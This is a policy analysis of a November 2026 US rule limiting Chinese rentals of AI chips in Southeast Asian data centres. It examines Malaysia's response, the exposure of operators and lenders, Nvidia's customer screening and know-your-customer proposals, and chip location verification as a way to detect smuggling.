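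The same day, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had already told Trump this in Manila, on the sidelines of a summit of Southeast Asian leaders.

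Malaysia has resisted Washington, as reported, but Anwar's refusal concerned chip manufacturing. He did not say that Malaysia would resist the November 2026 rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers, although he said Malaysia had concerns about it.

The evidence for the other three hubs is much thinner. Singapore's complaint about American cooperation in the Megaspeed case, Huawei's 2025 offer of chips to Thailand and Runjian's agreement with Indonesian partners all came before BIS announced the rule, so none shows a government turning to Chinese suppliers because of the new controls.

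*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's professed neutrality as part of its appeal to investors and notes that US lawmakers were trying to add more export controls to the annual defense bill. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes two dilemmas for Southeast Asian countries: whether to align their technology with either the US or China, and how to prevent illegal diversion of chips. So far Malaysia has acted much more on diversion than on alignment.

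### American investment and trade

Malaysia has much more at stake with the United States than one AI project. Anwar cited a $15 billion project by Google, which is about 30 times the budget of the national AI system. Mustaffa reported that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. American companies are among the largest investors. The News International puts Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at 233 billion ringgit, or about $58 billion. BIS has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so Malaysia has to consider that trade when it decides how strictly to enforce the rule.

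Anwar said he would accept the American condition on chip exports because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

Malaysia and the United States also signed a reciprocal trade agreement in October 2025, in which Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls. It is uncertain how firmly the agreement binds Malaysia now. The State Department still cited it in September 2026 when Bloomberg asked about the Huawei project. In December, Anwar referred to "existing agreements" but said the two governments were still negotiating the terms for chips.

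These ties give hub governments a lot to lose from openly defying Washington, but these governments can still hedge in smaller ways. Malaysia added Huawei to its 5G plans while American companies were investing heavily in its data centers. It could also use Huawei for one government AI system if it expected Washington to complain but take no further action.

### What private operators buy

Private operators own or house most of the region's AI chips, and they may choose differently from their governments. They need customers, who generally prefer Nvidia chips.

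One operator has already had to replace a large customer because of a US investigation, and it did not need Huawei to do so. Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed. In February 2026 it told its lenders that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, had taken over all of that capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). This is only one case, and it happened while demand was strong and the new rule did not exist.

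The November 2026 rule exempts American companies, which gives landlords another reason to do this, because a landlord that loses a Chinese tenant can look for an American one. A Malaysian-owned cloud operator is in a harder position because it needs its own chips and isn't exempt. If operators turn to Huawei, companies like this will probably be the first.

Southeast Asian hubs could not easily make money from data centers that run on Huawei's Ascend chips. ByteDance would have little reason to train its models on Ascend chips in Johor when it could use them in China. Local customers might accept the chips at a low enough price, especially for running finished models, but Huawei has few to spare for export.

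Chinese cloud companies were expanding abroad before the chip controls began, so a new Alibaba or Huawei data center in Southeast Asia is not in itself a sign that the controls backfired. In 2021, Beijing published a three-year plan that encouraged data-center operators to go overseas, especially to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure program, according to The Star. The controls put these companies at a disadvantage in AI work by limiting their access to Nvidia chips. They could still use Huawei chips to serve customers in the region, where a finished model matters more than the hardware that runs it.

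## What the controls cost operators, lenders and chip sellers

Operators in the hubs built much of their capacity with borrowed money, and much of it for Chinese tenants. If those tenants leave, the operators will still owe interest on half-empty buildings, which gives them a reason to look for other customers or other chips. The size of the losses therefore affects whether the controls backfire. By early December 2026, lenders had delayed billions of dollars of loans, but little space had emptied.

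### Who has money at stake

Malaysia depends heavily on data centers. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021, according to Mustaffa. In *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*, Latiff and Kok (2026) put Malaysia's approvals since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit ($95 billion) and said data-center projects had helped its construction sector grow 6 percent in the third quarter.

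Malaysia's 117 approved data centers could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, almost 17 times the 1,400 megawatts of capacity that the industry estimates the country has now. If most of the additional capacity were never built, Malaysia would lose expected growth, but few people would lose money they had already put in, because approved investment has not necessarily been spent.

The losses from an existing data center would fall on several companies. Garcia Herrero finds that 84 percent of the region's capacity is leased and 16 percent is self-built, compared with 48 percent in the United States. Landlords like DayOne borrow to build data centers, and cloud operators like Aolani borrow to buy chips. When a Chinese customer leaves, the cloud operator loses income first, and the landlord loses income too if the operator can no longer pay its rent.

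Bridge and DayOne, which both depend on ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. DayOne's prospectus for a US share listing shows that one customer provided 69.2 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026). The Information identified that customer as ByteDance. DayOne took in $512 million in those six months and had $4.43 billion of borrowings at the end of June. At an assumed 7 percent interest rate, it would owe lenders about $310 million a year. Losing ByteDance would cut its revenue from about $1 billion a year to about $315 million, leaving almost nothing after interest for electricity, staff or new buildings.

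DayOne is better protected than this suggests. Its contracts typically run 10 to 15 years and are "take-or-pay", so customers owe the money whether or not they use the space (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*). ByteDance has reserved 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses. It could lawfully keep using much of this space, because the November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommendation systems and ordinary video storage servers contain no advanced AI chips. A cloud operator that rents out chips for training language models has no such protection.

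Data centers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion since 2023 in syndicated loans, which several lenders share. Garcia Herrero attributes 31 percent of this lending to Southeast Asian banks, 19 percent to European banks and 12 percent to Chinese banks. She could trace only $3.6 billion of loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that earn over 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese customers, but she warns that the data are scarce.

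Chinese banks are more exposed through ByteDance itself. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion to a ByteDance loan reportedly meant for data centers in the region. Repayment depends on ByteDance's whole business rather than on the rent from a data center in Johor.

### Share prices and stalled loans

The first losses came before the rule, while investors were worrying about Megaspeed. In the week of November 10, YTL Power, a Malaysian company that runs data centers and works with Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit. On November 13, Teoh reported that banking executives said about half of all financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia were on hold, and that they expected delays of up to six months. Unlike the share price, the bankers' figure is an estimate, made by people who had seen some of the deals. BIS had not yet announced the rule, so the rule can't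 have put those deals on hold, although the bankers were already waiting for Washington to act.

On November 17, the day after the announcement, YTL Power fell nearly 10 percent, and several Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers of data-center equipment lost more than 5 percent. MN Holdings, another Malaysian company, fell as much as 19.35 percent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Five data-center stocks fell far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling, according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026). These falls reflect investors' fears and don't measure operators' actual losses.

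Two American banks had become cautious even earlier. Before BIS announced the rule, Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to a potential loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge that makes the company responsible for following US export controls, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). A breach could let the banks declare a default. On November 18, Dina noted that about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms.

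A week later, more lenders had become cautious. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarizes a Bloomberg report that four loans totaling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. They included Bridge's loan, $480 million for Aolani and $372 million for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba. None had been canceled. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026) adds that a private credit fund had withdrawn from a $300 million loan for a Thai data center.

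By December, Zankore, an Indonesian cloud operator that Nvidia is helping to develop, was in a similar position. It had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had drawn none of it, and the banks' efforts to bring in other lenders had stalled. According to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, Zankore's lenders were asking whether it could legally import the chips and use them to serve remote customers. Lenders may start requiring borrowers to show a US license before drawing money to buy chips. Outside the Southeast Asian hubs, lenders also want to know whether PaleBlueDot, a California company, needs a license for a South Korean site intended for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu.

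The gloomiest forecast comes from one unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen", because operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price and had reserved about half of it for Chinese clients. Losing half the capacity would require nearly all the Chinese demand to disappear and nobody to replace it. His account also suggests that operators had signed for some of this capacity before they had firm customers. An analyst at Macquarie Capital instead expects a "slowdown, not a halt" (Young 2026, *‘Chilling effect’*).

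Some of the financial trouble would have happened without the BIS rule. In September, a senior Barclays banker said that lenders in the Asia-Pacific region already considered their exposure to data centers very high, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). The Australian operator Firmus shelved a $5 billion share listing on October 9, and by October 21 DayOne was considering a smaller or later one. Two days before BIS announced the rule, the Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026) described banks around the world cutting back data-center loans and charging higher interest. DayOne has since put its listing on hold, but the rule is only partly responsible.

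Lenders have also stayed. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January 1 and December 2, 45 percent more than in 2025. Most of that came before the rule, so the total doesn't show how much they can still borrow. Singapore bankers expect the slowdown in loans for AI chips to last six to twelve months. S&P analysts think that even if Washington reversed the rule, lenders would stay cautious because they have seen how far US policy can reach.

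### What could fill an empty data center

American cloud companies are the most plausible replacements, because they can import chips for their non-Chinese customers without a license under the country control. Analysts at CGS International expect them to benefit. By June 2026, data centers in Malaysia had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of electricity, and about 30 percent was linked to US companies. Those 2.5 gigawatts are more than three times the roughly 700 megawatts that serve the Chinese market in Malaysia today. American companies evidently want to expand there, and moving into a finished building would save them the 8.5 to 12 months that DayOne needs to build one.

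Zenlayer's takeover of Megaspeed's space at Bridge shows that such a replacement can work, although it happened before the rule. Many American companies may prefer their own buildings, and those 2.5 gigawatts may already be tied to other sites. An American tenant doesn't solve the problem if its own customer is Chinese. Oracle, which provided about 15 percent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, needs a license to keep renting large clusters to ByteDance.

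Local customers are a weaker prospect. A Malaysian bank or university could rent already installed chips without a new license, and some might rent more at a lower price. But no local company is known to have taken over a large block of space from a Chinese one. Local cloud operators that want to bring in their own chips face the same license requirement as Zankore, and their lenders have the same doubts.

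Chinese chips in Malaysian data centers would be the clearest sign that the controls had backfired, but there are too few to supply them on a large scale. The Inner Mongolian campus that uses Huawei chips has about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, filling 700 megawatts in Malaysia would take about 390,000 H100-equivalents, or 44 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. One 20-megawatt hall would need only about 11,000, which Huawei could spare if it wanted a showcase.

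Loan terms can also discourage operators from installing Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS has warned that using the chips may violate US export controls, so a borrower with a clause like Bridge's could risk a default by installing them. An operator that borrowed from Chinese banks might avoid such a clause. If Chinese banks replace Western banks as lenders to operators with Chinese tenants, Huawei could find it easier to sell to those operators later. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

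The remaining possibility is that the space stands idle. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, argues that lenders and chip suppliers are freezing the industry at the same time. He calls this a coordinated movement, but the reports he relies on describe companies responding separately to the same rule. His concern is more convincing for unfinished projects, which need both new loans and new chips, than for full data centers with long contracts. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, pointed out that an operator could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

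An idle data center could help China politically, even without a sale for Huawei, if the host government blamed Washington for the loss and became more willing to accept Chinese offers. So far, Malaysia's ministers have asked for clearer rules and told operators to comply.

### What American suppliers stand to lose

Nvidia has already given up some sales by halting server shipments to the hubs. When The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported this on November 26, it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro also lose sales.

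Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to how much the hubs are worth to the company, because it bills many customers in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere.

Before the rule, ServerNews reported a forecast that Chinese rentals abroad would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If two-thirds of the increase were in Southeast Asia, operators there would have needed another 1.2 million. Nvidia makes about 880,000 H100-equivalents in two weeks, so by a rough estimate, losing all of that growth would reduce its sales by less than three weeks of production, or about 5 percent of a year's output. It would lose less if it sold the chips elsewhere. Analysts at DBS, a Singapore bank, expect the rule to shift investment toward places with fewer regulatory hurdles, where many buyers would presumably still want Nvidia chips.

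This estimate leaves out customers with no Chinese business who give up on getting licenses. It also leaves out what Nvidia could lose as a financial backer. The company has offered some cloud operators and AI labs loan guarantees, support for the resale value of their chips and promises to rent computing power from them. If an operator with such a guarantee loses its customers, Nvidia may have to cover part of the loss.

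Oracle could lose more in proportion to its business in the region. Its reported agreement with Tencent alone is worth $7 billion over five years, and ByteDance is a larger customer. If BIS refuses licenses, Oracle will have to find other users for the chips while still paying for the buildings.

### Signs of which outcome is happening

Garcia Herrero lists several early indicators. Most had little to show by early December.

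| Indicator | What it could show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | A fall would suggest that Chinese demand is leaving | The B300 price was down 7 percent since the end of October |
| Malaysian server imports | A recovery in Nvidia servers would point to American tenants; Huawei servers would point to a backfire | December is the first full month under the rule |
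| US licenses for Chinese tenants | Approvals would keep existing data centers full | No approvals were publicly known |
| Canceled leases and projects | Cancellations would show where space is emptying | Moonshot had dropped its Indonesian deal, and DayOne was ending an 18-megawatt lease |
| New tenants | Their nationality and choice of chips would show who is replacing Chinese customers | The known case, Zenlayer, predates the rule |

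DayOne canceled its lease with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, after the company was blacklisted, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The cancellation is therefore evidence about the Entity List more than about the limits on renting.

Rental prices are hard to interpret because the rule affects both supply and demand. The loss of Chinese customers pushes prices down, while a halt in new shipments pushes them up by making the chips already in the region scarcer. Prices could therefore stay steady even if many operators lost their largest customers.

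Server imports are similarly ambiguous evidence, because they will probably fall while Nvidia withholds shipments, even if American companies are ready to move in. A continued fall after shipments resume would be better evidence of lost demand. Customs figures would also need to show which chips the servers contain, because a server from a factory in China doesn't necessarily contain Huawei chips.

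## Screening cloud customers as a middle path

Washington could allow exports of advanced AI chips to the hubs, but only to cloud operators that check who their customers are, turn some away and report the largest users. Operators would keep much of their business and have less reason to consider Huawei's chips. US officials would also learn who uses American chips in the region.

Banks have long had to check who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed extending these checks to companies that sell computing power for AI. In 2024, Heim and several colleagues proposed a fuller design, in which cloud operators would also keep records and enforce rules for governments. Both proposals dealt with dangerous AI models in general as well as export controls. The practical problem for the hubs is whether an operator in Johor can tell that a customer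 is Chinese, and what it should do when it finds out.

### A request for 2,000 chips

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 H100s for a year from a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor. Tencent's reported discount from Oracle implies a standard price of about $2.80 per chip per hour, so the contract would be worth about $49 million.

The operator first checks who the customer is by requesting registration papers, the directors' names, bank details and a description of the planned work. In Singapore, it can use the company register to confirm that the company exists and see its age, directors and shareholders. A company founded last month with no staff and no products would need to explain why it wants $49 million of computing power.

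Next, the operator traces the customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. This is easy if the shareholders are well-known companies, and much harder if the main shareholder is a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Singapore companies must keep a list of the people who ultimately control them, but the public can't see it, so the operator depends on the customer for a copy. A shareholder may also hold shares on someone else's behalf.

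Operators also have to check where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, because under US rules a company counts as Chinese if either has its headquarters in China, whatever its owners' nationality. INF Tech, which rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, is based in Shanghai, but Tom's Hardware describes its founder, Qi Yuan, as a Chinese-born American citizen. An operator that checked only his nationality would have wrongly concluded that the company wasn't Chinese.

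The operator then checks the company, its directors and its owners against the Entity List and sanctions lists. Software does this in seconds, but it finds only names that a government has already listed. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, would have passed this check until late November 2026. DayOne dropped it as a tenant only after the US listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

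Measuring the request is simpler. Two thousand H100s have a TPP of about 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the limit in the November 2026 rule. If the customer is Chinese, the operator needs a license to serve it, unless the chips will only run commercial recommendation systems.

Once the chips are running, the operator watches for training on a large scale. It can estimate the arithmetic a customer has done by multiplying three numbers:

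C = N × r × t

N is the number of chips, r is the useful operations each performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. With 2,000 H100s at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the customer would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 145 days and 10²⁶ after about four years, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The 2023 presidential order behind an early US screening proposal used 10²⁶ as its interim threshold, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 4 × 10²⁵, would not have reached it. DeepSeek's V3 needed even fewer operations, and this customer could train a similar model in about two months.

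The formula doesn't show whether the work is training, but the operator can make an educated guess from electricity use and network traffic, without reading any of the customer's data. Training keeps all the chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users. A customer that knows about the checks could try to disguise its work.

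Finally, the operator keeps contracts, payment records and usage logs, reports its largest customers to a regulator and lets an auditor check the reports. The auditor can use electricity readings as independent evidence. For example, 2,000 busy H100s should draw about 3 megawatts at the rate DayOne's Nusajaya campus used electricity in 2024. If the meter shows 1 megawatt, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else.

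### What the landlord knows

The Johor operator probably leases its building. Its landlord knows much less about the 2,000 chips than the operator does.

| Question | What the operator can find out | What the landlord can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the rental contract? | The Singapore company | Nothing; its own contract is with the operator |
| Who owns that company? | Often the ultimate parent, unless the records are closed or false | Nothing |
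| Who logs in? | Accounts and network addresses, which the user can disguise | Nothing |
| How much computing does the customer use? | The number of chips and hours | Total electricity use for the operator's space |
| Is the customer training a model? | A reasonable guess | A weak guess from electricity use |
| What is the model for? | Usually only what the customer tells it | Nothing |

Resale is the problem the operator is least able to detect. The Singapore company may be an honest business that then rents the chips to a company in Shenzhen. The operator can forbid this in the contract, but if the final user connects through a server in Singapore, the network logs will show only the Singapore address.

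Checking a data center's tenant may not reveal who uses the chips. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. If YTL had checked its tenant, it would have found a Malaysian company with a parent in Singapore, but it would have had to ask about the tenant's customers to find Alibaba. Whoever controls the chips therefore has to do the screening, because a rule that applies only to building owners would miss most of the relevant customers.

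### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia already screens its buyers in the region. In mid-2026 it drew up a list of approved customers and more than halved the number it would supply in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Nvidia sent employees to data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips. Nvidia wanted to separate real businesses from shell companies set up to forward servers to China.

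These checks are much stricter than the ones that let Nvidia approve Megaspeed within four days. But outsiders can't judge how accurate they are, because Nvidia hasn't published its criteria. An excluded company might be a smuggler, or it might just have a shareholder it can't easily explain. Excluded companies can reapply if they make changes.

Nvidia also began to limit how much business its cloud partners do with China. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reported on November 3 that partners would have to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave the guidance verbally and that it covers new contracts worldwide. It was unclear whether partners had to obey.

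The cap is a poor measure of what Chinese labs can do. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese lab, three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and stay within the cap. An operator with 1,000 chips would break it by renting 500 to Chinese companies, though the November 2026 rule allows that without a license. The cap does make it harder to run a cloud company whose only real customer is ByteDance, but someone still has to decide whether to count chips, contracts or money. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the 51 percent as a share of revenue, which an operator could meet by charging its other customers more.

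### Government versions

The US government first proposed broad screening of cloud customers in January 2024. The proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and to report certain large training runs. It would have applied to Oracle but not to an independent Malaysian operator that bought its own chips. The Commerce Department never put the proposal into effect. In spring 2026, Zakaria still listed it in ChinaTalk among the steps that would let the United States measure Chinese computing power properly.

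Later that year, BIS tried screening operators instead of customers. Its Data Center Validated End-User program offered approved data centers a steady supply of chips without a license for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to tell US officials about its customers and security, and accept inspections. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS rule that Washington abandoned in May 2025, expanded the program. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have applied for one authorization covering data centers in many places. A Malaysian operator could have sought only a narrower approval for a single country.

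This program comes closest to a bargain with the hubs, because an operator that screens well gets its chips faster. The program does not appear in BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule.

The most detailed screening conditions now in force apply to chips going to China itself. Under the January 2026 licensing policy for the H200 and similar chips, an exporter must send the Bureau of Industry and Security a description of how the buyer screens its customers. The screening is meant to keep out military, intelligence and weapons users, so an ordinary Chinese internet company can pass.

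The same policy has an unusual condition that requires cloud businesses that buy the chips, and the customers who use them, to get BIS's permission before transferring the weights of a model trained on them to any end user not named in the license. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese lab from publishing such a model for public download. If BIS added a similar condition to licenses in the hubs, it would address a gap in the limits on renting, since a lab can otherwise copy a finished model home in under an hour. BIS would still struggle to prove where a particular model was trained.

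Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers and operators must screen customers to find out whether a license is required. BIS expects them to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The Johor operator therefore can't ignore a minority Chinese shareholder in the Singapore company, although a small stake alone would not make the company Chinese-headquartered.

| Version | Who checks | What triggers the check | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
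|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's approved list | Nvidia | A company wants to buy chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Japan | Supply or exclusion, with a chance to reapply | In use before Nvidia halted shipments to the hubs |
| Nvidia's 49% cap | Nvidia and its partners | New cloud contracts | Penalty not public | Reported, but possibly not mandatory |
| 2024 proposal | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer opens an account | Reports on certain large training runs | Never adopted |
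| Data Center Validated End-User program | US officials | An operator applies | Chips without individual licenses | Future unclear |
| January 2026 policy | The buyer, with details sent to BIS | A license application for certain chips going to China | Case-by-case decision | In force |
| November 2026 rule | Suppliers and operators | Large rentals to Chinese-headquartered customers | Case-by-case decision | In force |

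BIS could take the middle path without rewriting the November 2026 rule, by approving some Chinese rentals on condition that the operator reports chip use every month, forbids resale and admits inspectors. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment noted in May that BIS already had the power to attach cloud-use conditions to chip exports but had not historically used it.

### Shell companies and split orders

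Noah Tan lists three ways to defeat screening: anonymous shell companies can hide ownership, virtual private networks can disguise a user's location, and a customer can spread its work over several clusters. The Singapore company could combine all three methods. It could set up two sister companies, and each of the three companies could rent 700 H100s from a different operator. Each request would be below the limit in the November 2026 rule, and each operator would see an ordinary customer.

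No single operator can detect a split order. A regulator could see that 2,100 chips were going to related companies if operators reported even rentals well below the license limit and named the ultimate owners. Splitting the order also makes the chips much less useful for training one large model.

Large customers are harder to hide than small ones. A front company that wanted 36,000 chips for ByteDance would need hundreds of millions of dollars a year, skilled engineers and a believable use for the chips. Somebody at the operator, the bank or Nvidia would probably ask questions, whereas a front company that wanted 500 chips might not attract attention. If the people asking want honest answers, screening should therefore work best against the rentals that matter most for frontier training.

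### Whether operators want to know

The Johor operator stands to take in $49 million if it accepts the Singapore company's word. Suppose $15 million of that would be profit and the operator thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught if it overlooks a Chinese parent. The punishment would then have to cost it more than $150 million to deter it. Losing access to Nvidia's chips could cost an operator that much, but only if it still planned to expand.

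The conflict of interest can begin before an operator owns any chips. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, the Indonesian telecom company that became INF Tech's operator, bought the chips only after it had a customer. People familiar with the deal said the server supplier, Aivres, had found INF Tech first. A hardware sale of roughly $100 million thus depended on the customer that both companies were supposed to check. The deal was generally lawful at the time, but a screening rule would create the same conflict for other companies.

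Nvidia's interests are mixed as well. Its spokesperson defended Aolani's deal with ByteDance, telling Tom's Hardware that such business would bring "tens of billions of dollars" to the United States. Yet under pressure from Washington, Nvidia removed more than half of its customers in three countries, so it will give up sales when the threat is serious enough.

Lenders may be better enforcers than either. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you." An operator that needs new loans has to worry about a probe even if it has all the chips it wants. Independent audits would also help, especially if the regulator chose the auditor and the operator could not replace it.

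### Privacy and the cost to small firms

Screening gives operators and governments information about every customer, including those with no connection to China. A Malaysian bank may not want an American agency to know how much computing power it rents, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has already complained about American courts' access to data held abroad.

However, operators can report most of the useful information without reading customers' files, including who owns a customer, how many chips it uses and for how long. Zakaria suggests that lawyers and policymakers look for the least intrusive ways to give the government what it needs for security. One option would be for Malaysia to keep the register and share only the entries for large or Chinese-owned customers. This would fit with the monitoring law Malaysia is already considering, but the United States would have to trust it to keep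 the register properly.

Compliance costs are proportionally highest for small operators, because much of the work is the same however many chips they own. A proper screening program that cost $1 million a year would take about 2 percent of an operator's revenue from 2,000 H100s at the standard price, but about 40 percent if it had only 100.

The official estimates are much lower, but they cover only the forms. BIS expected its January 2026 policy to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, warned that just collecting the information needed to apply would burden exporters. Analysts in Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* expected Nvidia's approved list to cause legitimate buyers longer waits and higher costs more often than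 refusals.

Those costs could cause a smaller version of the backfire that screening is meant to prevent. The Next Web argues that cutting off regional buyers sends business to suppliers with fewer compliance demands, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. Huawei has few chips to spare for now, but it might still be able to supply a small operator, which needs only a few hundred.

Washington could reduce the problem by requiring only a basic identity check and a short report for small rentals. Noah Tan proposes strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits when a customer passes a certain amount of computing power. That would spare most small operators. It would also suit BIS, which already struggles to police hardware shipments, according to Government Accountability Office assessments that Tan cites.

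### Whether it is enough to know

Identifying cloud customers can slow Chinese frontier training only if someone then refuses or reduces their rentals. Suppose a data-center operator in Johor discovers that a Singapore company seeking to rent 2,000 chips belongs to Alibaba, reports this to BIS and rents it the chips anyway. Alibaba would have as much computing power as it would without the screening.

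BIS could make screening stricter by allowing inference and refusing training, but operators can only estimate which one a customer is doing. It could also limit how many chips each Chinese parent company rents across all the hubs. This would be easier to enforce, because operators can count chips far more reliably than they can judch what customers use them for. But it would require a shared register to catch split orders, and if the limit were low enough to hinder frontier training, operators would lose much of the Chinese business that screening was supposed to save.

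Screening can do somewhat more if the aim is to keep out the Chinese military. It can stop listed companies from renting under their own names and make it harder for them to use front companies. But a civilian lab can share a model with the military after training it. The January 2026 policy limits transfers of model weights to prevent this, though the operator can't enforce those limits once the customer has a copy.

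The best reply is that Washington is making policy without basic facts. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers rent 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and he found that rentals from smaller specialist cloud companies were the least understood part. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing these companies for computing power but could not find out how many companies agreed. With mandatory reports, BIS would learn whether the hubs provide closer to 15 or 30 percent of China's computing power and how much of it goes to large clusters. It could then refuse the few rentals that matter most and allow the rest.

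American officials would also keep their leverage, because they could still cut off a customer they knew about. Knowing this, some Chinese companies would accept the reporting in return for chips they can't get at home, while others would look harder for operators that don't report. Washington would learn a lot about the companies that accepted reporting, but it might end up knowing less about those that avoided it.

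Nvidia's behavior since November suggests that screening isn't yet reliable enough to replace licensing. Nvidia knows more about the region's operators than almost anyone, and it had spent months checking them. Yet it stopped server shipments to all four hubs while it and its partners worked out how to comply with the new rule, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Part of the delay may be ordinary legal caution, but Nvidia would have had less reason to stop all shipments if it fully trusted its approved list.

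### Checking where the chips are

Customer checks rely on the operator's honesty, and an operator that plans to send its chips to China will also lie about its customers. The Next Web reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips have sold in China for about $1 million each, close to double the US list price. At that price, an operator with 2,000 of the chips, or about 250 servers, could make a profit of roughly $125 million.

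Location verification is a way to catch this without visiting the building. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometers is:

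d = 100 × t

Here t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 1 millisecond, the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. It could be in Singapore, Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam, but not in Shenzhen, where a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the reply arrive sooner. Relaying the message through a computer in Johor wouldn't help either, because the chip in Shenzhen would still have to sign it.

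The method fails if someone extracts the secret key from the chip and puts it in another device near the server. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never answers, in which case the seller can't locate it but knows which operator to visit. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would decline an optional check, so it is of little use against them unless Nvidia or BIS makes it a condition of supply.

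Location checks don't prevent remote access. If ByteDance uses 36,000 chips in Johor from an office in Beijing, the checks will correctly show that every chip is in Johor. But they could replace part of the country control, which is aimed at diversion. A university poses much less risk of diversion if regular checks confirm that its chips are still in Malaysia. BIS could let such buyers import chips freely and have its licensing staff focus on operators that rent large clusters to Chinese companies.

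## Whether the rule can be enforced and will last

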